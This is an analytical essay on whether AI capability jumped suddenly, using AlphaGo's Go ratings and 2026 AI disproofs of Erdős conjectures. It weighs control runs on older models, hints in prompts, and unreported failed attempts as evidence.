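A low probability doesn't show that AlphaGo's move was good. A beginner's blunder can be just as improbable by the same standard, and a network trained on grandmaster games would probably have given Deep Blue's rook move a tiny probability too. The two moves differ in what followed. Deep Blue lost immediately, while AlphaGo won its game, and professionals studied its move and came to accept it.

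Move 37 adds little to the case for a transition once the match results are known, because beating Lee Sedol already showed that AlphaGo was extremely strong. It had improved by playing against itself, and nothing in that kind of training holds a program to human conventions when other moves win more often. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over centuries, and later replaced some of them with its own.

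### The ratings of Go programs

The most useful evidence on whether Go programs suddenly improved in 2016 is the strength of earlier programs. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, plots public games between people and leading programs from 1989 on. At the end of 1997, for example, three trainee professionals each gave Handtalk an 11-stone head start. One trainee won and two lost, which put Handtalk at about 6 kyu, the level of a moderate amateur.

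The page explains why progress was uneven. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs because the programs couldn't make good use of them. A search method introduced in 2006 made better use of them, and from late 2014 programmers began to add neural networks. The page also warns that the programs ran on very different hardware. Programs at a November 2014 event ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo played Fan Hui eleven months later using 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which neural networks usually run.

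That match led Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, to speak of a "large, sudden jump in strength". The policy researcher Miles Brundage was less sure. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published on the eve of the match against Lee Sedol, he asked how much of the gain would remain after adjusting for hardware, data and effort.

He started with DeepMind's own tests of AlphaGo on different machines. The smallest version used 48 processors and one GPU. It was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two leading earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. The added hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, from amateur to professional level. A player with an 800-point lead wins about 99 games in 100.

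DeepMind went from 48 processors to 1,920, which is a little over five doublings, and from one GPU to 280, which is about eight. If computing power at a given price doubles every two years, that increase equals roughly 11 to 16 years of hardware progress in one step.

Effort had grown as well. Brundage put the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on its Go program, darkforest. Other Go programs were also improving faster. The best version of darkforest had gained two or three amateur grades within a few months, and Zen had briefly reached a high amateur rank in January 2016, reportedly by adding neural networks. A graph comparing AlphaGo with slightly older programs therefore overstated its lead. Constantin (2017) likewise notes in *Performance Trends in AI* that AlphaGo was notably better than its predecessors but used far more hardware and data.

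Forecasts had varied more than the press suggested. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had thought a victory like this was about a decade away. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. The trend line gave a better forecast than a leading expert's intuition. But progress had slowed in the years between, and Brundage admits that a later extrapolation would probably have given a later date.

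Brundage reports that AlphaGo's networks outplayed all the existing programs even without searching ahead, which suggests a real advance in method. But Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* finds no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in the algorithms. Brundage thought that AlphaGo combined networks with search in a new way, but that it was too early to tell how much this would matter elsewhere.

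He wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether AlphaGo was a break from the trend once hardware, data and effort were taken into account. To find out, someone would have had to run AlphaGo and darkforest on equal hardware, or run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as DeepMind's, and he knew of no such test. He also couldn't say how much the games AlphaGo had learned from, which DeepMind had collected from an online Go server, contributed to its performance. Sempere writes in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* that the research group AI Impacts later listed hardware-adjusted Go ratings as a particularly important case to check.

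Whether to adjust for AlphaGo's extra hardware depends on the question. The hardware made the program stronger, so it should count when the question is how strong the world's best Go program was. On that measure, Brundage allowed that AlphaGo may have arrived a few years early, which would be a modest level jump. If the question is whether the methods had suddenly improved, the extra hardware should be taken out, and then it is unclear whether there was a jump at all.

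### What experts know about difficulty

Expert surprise still has some value as evidence. Chess and Go have long records of play between programs and people, but most problems have no such record. Often the only record of a problem's difficulty is what specialists have learned by failing to solve it. They know which approaches people have tried and roughly how far each one got. Aaronson's shock at the lower bound on matrix multiplication drew on that sort of knowledge, which no benchmark contained.

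For the purposes of Bayes' rule, a good expert is someone rarely surprised by ordinary progress. Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of being surprised if there was a sudden rise in capability and a 10% chance if there was not. If the probability of a sudden rise was 5% beforehand, the expert's surprise raises it to 24%. The surprise of a casual observer, whose chances are 95% and 80%, raises it only to about 6%.

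In 2017, for example, a poker program called Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Its co-creator Noam Brown recalled, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, that people told his team they had not believed anyone could beat the best players by such a margin. Each evening the team gave the professionals a record of every hand the program had held, including those normally kept hidden, and the professionals still lost. A benchmark might have recorded the margin, but it took people who knew the game to see how remarkable it was to win by that much after giving away so much information.

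Experts can also judge afterwards whether a surprising move was good. Libratus often bet many times the amount already in the pot, a habit that professionals associated with bad players. After the competition, they said they would do it more often themselves. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, adopted some ideas from Diplodocus after facing it. Diplodocus, a program built by Meta, would abandon its home territory for positions that were easier to defend. Zijlstra matched its results in one tournament for a long time, although he still considers its opening as Germany too risky. By contrast, nobody adopted Deep Blue's rook move. A change in how experts play is better evidence of a program's strength than their first reaction, because by then they have had time to rule out a fluke.

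Even so, experts can know what is hard for people without knowing how fast machines are improving. The poker professionals understood their game extremely well, but according to Brown, they judged the machines by a 2015 competition, which that year's program had lost.

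## Checking whether earlier systems could have found the same solution

Few people try the same problem on an earlier system, but several did after an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. Their control runs show that an older model could already do a great deal, and that comparing two models fairly is hard.

### Erdős's conjecture and the disproof

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs, among n points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates the question with nine dots and a distance of one inch. Placing the dots an inch apart in a line makes 8 such pairs, and placing them in a three-by-three grid with the same spacing makes 12.

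For large n, Erdős got more pairs out of a grid by using a longer distance than the one between neighbours. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, every point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of exactly √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 turns these into unit distances. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, and Erdős showed that the total can reach n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs per point keeps rising, but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

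Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. For any positive ε, he expected the maximum to fall below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant multiple of n^(4/3), well above the bound he conjectured, so the conjecture could still have been false.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed positive ε, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and simplified it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their worked example has an ε of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value is enough. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*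 reports that one of the nine, Will Sawin of Princeton University, obtained a much larger gain of about 1% for each doubling of the number of points. That corresponds to an ε of about 0.014.

The construction uses algebraic number theory, which most experts had not expected to help. Erdős's grid already involves a little of it. The point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, and these "Gaussian integers" can be added, multiplied and factorised much like ordinary whole numbers. They belong to a number field, a system of numbers closed under addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The degree of a number field is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. This field has degree 2, and there are richer fields of higher degree.

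The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one richer field and take larger and larger pieces of it. Sawin explains that this is discouraging because the calculation gives Erdős's old bound again for every field. It gives no reason to think that a field of higher degree would be any better.

OpenAI's model kept the size of the piece fixed and raised the degree. In a suitable field of degree 2f, each number corresponds to a list of f complex numbers, so the field's integers form a regular lattice in a space of f complex dimensions. The proof scales this lattice so that it contains many steps whose length is exactly 1 in every coordinate. It then takes N lattice points in a bounded region and writes the number of such steps as u^f. Keeping only one coordinate of each lattice point gives N points in the ordinary plane, and each step joins pairs of them that are one unit apart.

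If N is A^f, then u^f equals N^(log u/log A). The number of available steps is therefore a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős had thought impossible for unit distances. Some steps lead out of the region, and this loss is severe in high dimensions, so u has to be large enough to outweigh it. Fields with the necessary properties come from Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich's work on infinite towers of number fields. Coding theorists had already used such towers, so the model did not have to invent them.

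### Why mathematicians had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put this one on a list of the top ten in April. He expected AI to make progress on some of them eventually, but not within a month. After reading the proof, he said that to find it, a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to finish. Each of these is plausible on its own, but they rarely occur together.

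Noga Alon of Princeton stressed that many people had tried to solve the problem. He thought every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had considered it, and he called the solution an outstanding achievement. Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of the problem. She believes the experts who wrote the commentary would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier and they had spent a similar amount of time looking.

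These opinions are compatible. Bloom thinks most of the human effort went into proving the conjecture, and eighty years of failed attempts to prove a false statement are little evidence of how hard it is to disprove. Arul Shankar reports that the model, by contrast, spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman did briefly look for one, using number fields whose degree stayed bounded. He thought of raising the degree, but found the idea intimidating and knew it often fails. He also warns against calling a proof obvious once someone has finished it.

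The disproof is therefore better evidence of patience and wide knowledge than of a new kind of mathematical thinking. An Ars Technica article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted calls the disproof the next step in a fast progression rather than a radical break. Language models struggled with arithmetic three years earlier, excelled in high-school competitions by 2025, and were contributing to research in constrained settings by January 2026.

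### Gowers's measure of a proof's difficulty

W. T. Gowers, a Fields Medalist, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it.

Gowers's reason was that a proof would probably have required a major new idea. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had needed several surprising ideas to solve Erdős's related problem about the number of different distances among n points, and their methods had not settled the unit-distance problem. But Gowers could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He added that he did not know whether this had happened.

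To make the distinction more precise, Gowers described a measure of difficulty that his research group at Cambridge had discussed. It starts from the shortest string of bits that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct a proof. An expert who lacks a k-bit hint could simply try all 2ᵏ strings of that length, so Gowers suggests a score of roughly

2ᵏ + t

where t is the time an expert needs once the hint is available. A longer hint lowers t but raises 2ᵏ. Suppose, for illustration, that trying one hint costs as much as one hour of work, and that an expert needs 10,000 hours with a 5-bit hint, 500 hours with a 10-bit hint and 50 hours with a 15-bit hint. The totals are 10,032, 1,524 and 32,818. Of these three, the 10-bit hint is the cheapest route to the proof, so the score is 1,524.

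For the unit-distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. In a book of standard hints this would take one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers had never considered disproving the conjecture, so he would have learned more than one bit from it. For a mathematician who had given the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint carries 4.3 bits of surprisal. Another general hint would be to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third hint, which was to try number fields of increasing degree but work with prime ideals (the counterparts of prime numbers in a field) of bounded size. He thought it would help substantially, though the rest would probably not be routine.

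Gowers had the impression that the whole sequence is fairly short, and that a sequence leading to Guth and Katz's proof would be considerably longer. He admitted he was "speculating wildly", and nobody has measured either length. The formula also leaves out the time spent exploring partial hints. Even so, it gives a reason to treat the May disproof as weaker evidence of a transition than a proof of the conjecture would have been. Gowers did not expect that reassurance to last, and bet that AI would soon solve many problems whose solutions people could not dismiss as easier than expected.

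Measuring how much a hint helps is also useful for judging control runs, because the operator of an older model usually tells it something that the first solver had to work out.

### Running the problem on other models

Erik Hoel argued in The Intrinsic Perspective that OpenAI had implicitly presented its unreleased model as a step up in capability, and that such a claim needs controls. Without them, the success might be due to a broad search through Erdős's problems, this problem being unusually easy, or slightly better prompting.

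The mathematician Xiao Ma provided a partial control almost at once by getting GPT-5.5 Pro, which any paying customer could use, to produce the disproof. Hoel read the transcript and thought Ma had given the model fairly little help. Ma told the model that a disproof already existed, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. Hoel thought a simple program could supply such prompts. But a reader can't work out a success rate from a single transcript without knowing how many other conversations failed.

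*Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on 26 October, measured how often GPT-5.5 Pro could disprove the conjecture. A small program took the model through three stages (brainstorm, execute and review) with web search switched off. All eight independent trials produced disproofs that were "correct or essentially correct". The model used an average of 106,700 reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates while working on an answer. If its success rate were 50%, the chance of eight successes in a row would be only 1 in 256, so with these prompts GPT-5.5 Pro very probably solves the problem more often than not.

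The same can't be said with confidence of the model that made the discovery. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) reports Sébastien Bubeck's statement that the internal model succeeded in 50% of trials when OpenAI reran the same prompt. The public model's higher success rate more likely reflects differences in prompts, computing budgets or standards for success than greater ability. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing its model used, so nobody outside the company can correct for a difference in computing budgets.

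Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, tried the problem on another company's model, running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro offline inside an elaborate harness. After 15 rounds of exploration, the model had written a 22-page draft that reached the construction's central architecture, and it was working towards the bound. They present this as the rediscovery of a strategy, which is a weaker result than a complete and checked proof. According to Bloom, though, choosing that strategy was much of what had made the problem hard for people.

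These runs undermine the idea that only OpenAI's unreleased model could have found the disproof. They are weaker evidence about when the ability first appeared. Huang's sum-product study, described below, used a version of GPT-5.5 Pro dated 23 April 2026, only 27 days before OpenAI's announcement, so a level jump could have occurred between GPT-5.5 Pro and the models before it. Hoel asked about GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3, but there appear to be no published trials that answer his question.

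### Leaked answers, helpful prompts and better harnesses

A control run is misleading if the older model has seen the answer. The model might find a published proof by searching the web, or have learned one in training if the company updated it after publication. Huang addressed both risks by turning off web search and using a model released before OpenAI published its disproof. The eight disproofs also varied and did not merely reproduce earlier AI-generated ones, which is further evidence against copying.

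Prompts are a subtler problem. The unit-distance study calls its three-stage procedure problem-agnostic, but that describes only the instructions on how to work. The problem statement could still hint at the solution. Huang (2026) shows how in a companion experiment, *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, which applied a similar procedure to another Erdős conjecture, made jointly with Endre Szemerédi.

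According to the sum-product conjecture, if you take a large finite set of m numbers and form all the sums and products of two members, at least one of the number of different sums and the number of different products must be close to m². For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 7 different sums and 9 different products, and 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 10 sums and 7 products. Inspired by the unit-distance disproof, Bloom, Sawin and two other mathematicians showed that the conjecture is false for real numbers. Their counterexamples, too, use number fields of ever higher degree.

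GPT-5.5 Pro disproved the conjecture in 7 of Huang's 8 trials. In the other, it got stuck on an unproductive plan and identified the gap in its own argument. Like the human proof, five of the seven proofs multiply a set of units (integers of the field whose reciprocals are also integers of the field) by a second set. The other two use no units and need less number theory. With only eight trials, a 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. Even the lower end is high for a conjecture that had been open for decades.

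The model did get help, because its instructions said that mathematicians had accepted a recent proof of the theorem, and the theorem stated that counterexamples exist. If the unit-distance trials used similar wording, the model had help there too.

Huang notes that an operator who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can ask for a proof in some runs and a disproof in others, which takes about twice as much computing. This matches Gowers's way of measuring hints, in which an operator without a one-bit hint has two possibilities to try. Learning that somebody has solved the problem can help more. Suppose that 10 problems in a list of 1,000 are within a model's reach. An operator who doesn't know which ones will use about 100 times as much computing per success as one who does, so the information is equivalent to about 6.6 bits. Telling the model that the problem has been solved may also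 make it keep trying for longer.

Knowing which problem is solvable mostly saves the operator from wasting effort on the others. The model still has to do all the number theory, so this knowledge hardly weakens the conclusion that GPT-5.5 Pro was capable of the proof. Hints about the method weaken that kind of conclusion more. Bubeck published a transcript in which GPT-5.5 Pro disproved the sum-product conjecture, but a key prompt had supplied the unit-distance proof and told the model to use the same approach. Huang rightly treats that transcript as a human-guided test. It shows that the model could apply a method it was given to another problem, but not whether it could have found the method itself.

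A prompt with no mathematical content may still affect whether a model finds a proof. In July, OpenAI used its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a more than fifty-year-old problem about networks. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, writes that the model only had to be told not to give up. If so, a fair comparison would require giving an older model the same encouragement.

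The harness can also differ between the original run and the control. Lin and colleagues' harness generates many candidate strategies in parallel and has other copies of the model look for errors in them. It then merges random groups of candidates, along with the criticisms, into better ones. Once a strategy passes a separate check that it is specific enough, the harness turns it into a proof plan and divides the plan into sections. The model writes and reviews these sections, and the harness sends faulty ones back for another attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with this harness came from the model and the harness together, and perhaps neither would have got so far alone.

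That still counts as capability in the sense used here, but it doesn't show that anyone could have got the same result from the model when it first came out, before the harness existed. To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, someone would have to run the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. If the old model succeeded in the new harness and the new model failed in the old one, the success would be mostly due to the harness. No such comparison seems to exist for the unit-distance problem.

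### What happens over many attempts

Noam Brown, who co-created the poker program Libratus and now leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied to the news of Ma's run by saying, in Hoel's paraphrase, that the new model's real impact was to make such discoveries easier. Hoel was unimpressed and compared the hints to the magic feather that the elephant in *Dumbo* believes he needs to fly. Perhaps OpenAI's training had only removed the need to tell the model that the problem was already solved.

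Both of them could be right, because a small difference in ease can become a large difference in what a model achieves. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table uses invented rates of 0.002 for an old model and 0.05 for a new one.

| Attempts | Old model, p = 0.002 | New model, p = 0.05 |
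|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10 | 2% | 40% |
| 100 | 18% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1,500 | 95% | Almost 100% |

On average, the old model needs 500 attempts for its first success on this problem and the new one needs 20, so the new model is 25 times as efficient. That is a real improvement, and could even be a level jump. An operator who gives each model ten attempts will probably see the old one fail, and has a fair chance of seeing the new one succeed. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the old model can't solve the problem, because it would probably succeed if given 500 attempts.

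The difference matters most when somebody has to check the answers. If an expert needs two hours to read each attempted proof, finding the old model's first correct one takes about 1,000 hours, and finding the new model's takes about 40. Nobody is likely to spend 1,000 hours without a strong reason to believe a solution is there. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, which makes the reading harder. Automatic checking in a language such as Lean reduces the reading time, but only for arguments that someone has translated into that language.

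Hoel describes a similar case in computer security. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, its main example was a previously unknown software flaw that the model had found. Hoel says people later found the same flaw with existing models by searching thoroughly. He thinks Mythos was a real step forward, but also that few people had been willing to spend serious resources on such searches before.

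The formula can overstate an old model's chance of success, because its attempts are often not independent. A model that never considers number fields of increasing degree will fail 500 times for the same reason. Different prompts or a harness that requires varied strategies may help, but a single run isn't enough to determine the true value of p.

Showing that a model can't do something also takes far more runs than showing that it can. One correct proof from an older model shows that it could find the result, provided that nobody leaked the answer. Eight failures show much less, because a model that succeeds 31% of the time would still fail eight times in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out a success rate of 0.2% with the same confidence would take about 1,500 failures in a row. A company that reported a handful of failed runs of its previous model would have shown that the new model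 was more reliable, but not that the old one lacked the ability.

### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) announced further results, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. They cover fields including high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory and the complexity of arithmetic circuits. OpenAI also published walkthroughs of the reasoning, and Lin and colleagues note that a Lean certificate accompanies each result.

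The certificates make the ten results easier to trust than a proof that only people have checked, but they don't show whether an older model could have found the same proofs. As of early December, no one appears to have published a reproduction of any of the ten by an earlier model. GPT-5.5 Pro might manage several of them or none, so it would be a mistake to assume that they resemble the unit-distance disproof in this respect. The results span various fields, which makes it less likely that one lucky idea lies behind them all. But OpenAI calls the ten a selection, so their weight as evidence also depends on how many problems its models tried.

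The controls would be feasible. GPT-5.5 Pro predates the announcement, so with web search off it could not have seen the published proofs. Huang recorded an average of 132,400 reasoning tokens for the sum-product conjecture. At that average, eight trials on each of the ten problems would take about 10.6 million tokens. Harder problems might need many times more, and experts would have to read any proofs the model produced.

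## Counting the problems that were tried and not solved

A control run can show that an older model was able to solve a particular problem, but not how many other problems people tried before that one made the news. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call the announced solutions a numerator without a denominator, where the denominator is the number of problems or attempts behind them. A complete count is impossible, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges, because anyone can try an open problem, and someone who fails has little reason to announce it.

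### How more attempts produce a first success

Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of solving any given open problem, independently of the others. If its operator tries 20 problems, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. With 600 problems, it is about 95%. An operator who tried 20 problems last year and 600 this year would probably announce a first breakthrough this year, even if the model hadn't changed.

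Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a transition would have raised the success rate from 0.5% to 5%.

| Problems tried | Chance of a success at 0.5% | Chance of a success at 5% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 64% | 6.7 |
| 600 | 95% | Almost 100% | 1.05 |

If the probability of a transition was 5% beforehand, news of at least one success in 20 problems raises it to 26%. The same news from 600 problems raises it only to 5.2%. The number of successes would still be informative, since 600 problems should yield about 3 at the lower rate and about 30 at the higher one. So a long list can be better evidence than a short one, provided the operator reports the number of successes and not only the best result.

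Real problems differ in difficulty, and a model may solve a few of them nearly every time and the rest never. A longer list of problems still makes a first success more likely, because it is more likely to include one the model can solve.

### Two hundred conjectures drawn at random

One way to avoid selection bias is to pick problems at random and report on all of them. Jenne, Brown and colleagues did this in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), using conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. They used language models to filter out conjectures that seemed to be settled already, which left 1,924. They then sampled 200 papers and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures wouldn't dominate the sample.

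OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received each conjecture together with its paper, and could search the web. It had to give a proof, give a counterexample or report that the conjecture was unresolved. The unresolved conjectures went to a stronger version, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, with the first attempt attached. Those still unresolved went with both earlier attempts to GPT-6 Astra Pro, a version of the flagship model that OpenAI released in September. The last two passes had no web search.

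| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |
| All | | 200 | 70 | 55 | |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, but no expert verified any of them. A new instance of the model that produced each answer reviewed it, and 84% (about 105) passed. A model may well repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own work. Jenne and colleagues warn in bold type against reading their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

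Many of the answers would matter little even if they were correct. Of the counterexamples from the first two passes that survived review, the reviewing model classed about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. Five of the six from the third pass needed a less obvious modification. The reviewing model also judged that a significant portion of the early counterexamples exploited imprecise wording. One was a graph with a single point and another was the group with a single element, both of which the people who posed the conjectures had probably meant to exclude. Evolutionary algorithms find similar loopholes in badly written scoring rules.

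The proofs have a similar weakness. Nine of them concerned conjectures that somebody had already settled in a later preprint, and only three of those nine contained an independent argument. Others followed almost directly from known results. Researchers often publish a conjecture without having tried hard to settle it, so an "open" conjecture may be one that nobody has seriously attempted.

The study also can't show whether GPT-6 Astra Pro was a jump over its predecessors, because it received only the conjectures that the other models had failed to solve, and 7 of its 11 proofs built on their work. But the study shows that searching for a striking result has become cheap. If the median cost is typical, one pass over all 1,924 conjectures would cost about $1,900. Anyone who did that and published the best few answers would have an impressive list, whether or not the latest model was much better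 than the one before.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems chosen in advance

For a harder test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures in August 2026 from the 652 open problems then on his website. He had criticised using the whole site as a benchmark because many of the problems AI had solved there were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. For this list, he wanted problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

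The research organisation Epoch AI ran five models on the list. Each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none.

These scores alone barely distinguish the models. A model that solved 3% of such problems on average would score zero on a list of 68 about one time in eight. Repeated attempts are more informative. Epoch AI made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups, and these led to solutions to three more problems.

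| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at problems 74 and 126, each for less than $300. The other four models failed in all eight of their combined attempts. These problems were singled out because Astra had solved them in the benchmark, so it is fairer to set those two successes aside and compare its eight later successes with the eight failures. If all five models were equally good at these problems, a split this complete would happen by chance only about once in 13,000 times. That figure is approximate because the setups varied, but Astra was almost certainly better at these two problems. It is harder to tell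 from two problems how much better it is at mathematics in general.

Epoch AI gave 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures between two and five complete attempts each, 172 in all, and Astra solved none of them. It solved two problems every time, three sometimes and the others never, so a success rate of 3% doesn't mean that every problem had a 3% chance of being solved.

All the attempts together used over $220,000 of computing, while the 14 successful ones cost about $4,600. An announcement that described only the successes could have misled readers by leaving out about 98% of the spending.

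Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier search in which the number of statements tried is known. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements that one public library then had in Lean, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. But counting the successes can take as much care as counting the attempts. Some of the statements were parts or variants of a larger problem, so the nine came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of those.

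### The two First Proof batches

The First Proof project used questions that mathematicians had answered in their own research but whose answers they had not yet published, so no model could have seen them. The first batch, in February 2026, had ten questions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own tests, publicly available models confidently offered proofs for all ten, and two of the proofs were correct.

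OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten questions. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* recounts that OpenAI first said six answers were probably correct, then withdrew one. Human experts took part in the week-long effort, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that its methodology left a lot to be desired. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models, so their result would not have surprised him much.

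The organisers set tighter controls for the second batch, in June. They ran four AI systems themselves, without human help. They also published all the prompts and harnesses (Boldt, 2026, *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*). Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had produced them. For seven of the ten questions, at least one submission received a passing grade.

The steep rise from two in ten to seven in ten within four months is hard to interpret because the questions were different and the second figure counts a question as solved if any of the four systems passed. Four systems that each independently solved 26% of the questions would together solve about 70%. In practice, the systems probably tended to succeed on the same questions, so the best of them may have done considerably better than 26%. Each system's own score is a more useful measure of progress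 than the combined total.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

OpenAI has mostly announced its results without saying how many problems it tried. When it published ten results in August, Willison (2026) remarked that there was no information on how many problems it had failed to solve. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim in September to have solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but does not give the number tried.

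On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and this time it disclosed how many problems the model had tried. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports, citing the company's repository, that the model had been given roughly 4,000 problems. If each family counts as one success, the rate is about 9%. A model with a 0.5% success rate would have solved only about 20, so the number of attempts can't explain the result unless the model's success rate was already much higher than 0.5%.

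The 9% is still a rough figure. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems too. But some families contain only progress towards a solution, and some of the proofs may be wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 solved problems have machine-checkable code, or about 3% of the 4,000.

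It also reports that OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve. That omission matters more than the uncertainty in the total, because without the full list, nobody outside the company can judge how hard the 4,000 problems were or test an older model on them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* adds that the company withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem. OpenAI said the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but that average may leave out the failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that claims about solving problems with a single agent and a single prompt should count as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate them.

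Later in October, OpenAI announced further results, including a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* does not give the number of problems tried for that release.

Bloom's list offers a partial check on the October manuscripts. He fixed it before OpenAI published them, so OpenAI could not have chosen the problems to favour its model, and any that the model failed on or skipped remain on the list as unsolved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. Astra solved five of the 17 in Epoch AI's tests, so other people or AI systems solved the remaining 12 within about two months. That suggests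 a stronger model, a much larger computing budget, or both, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough to show which.

### Running successive models on the same list

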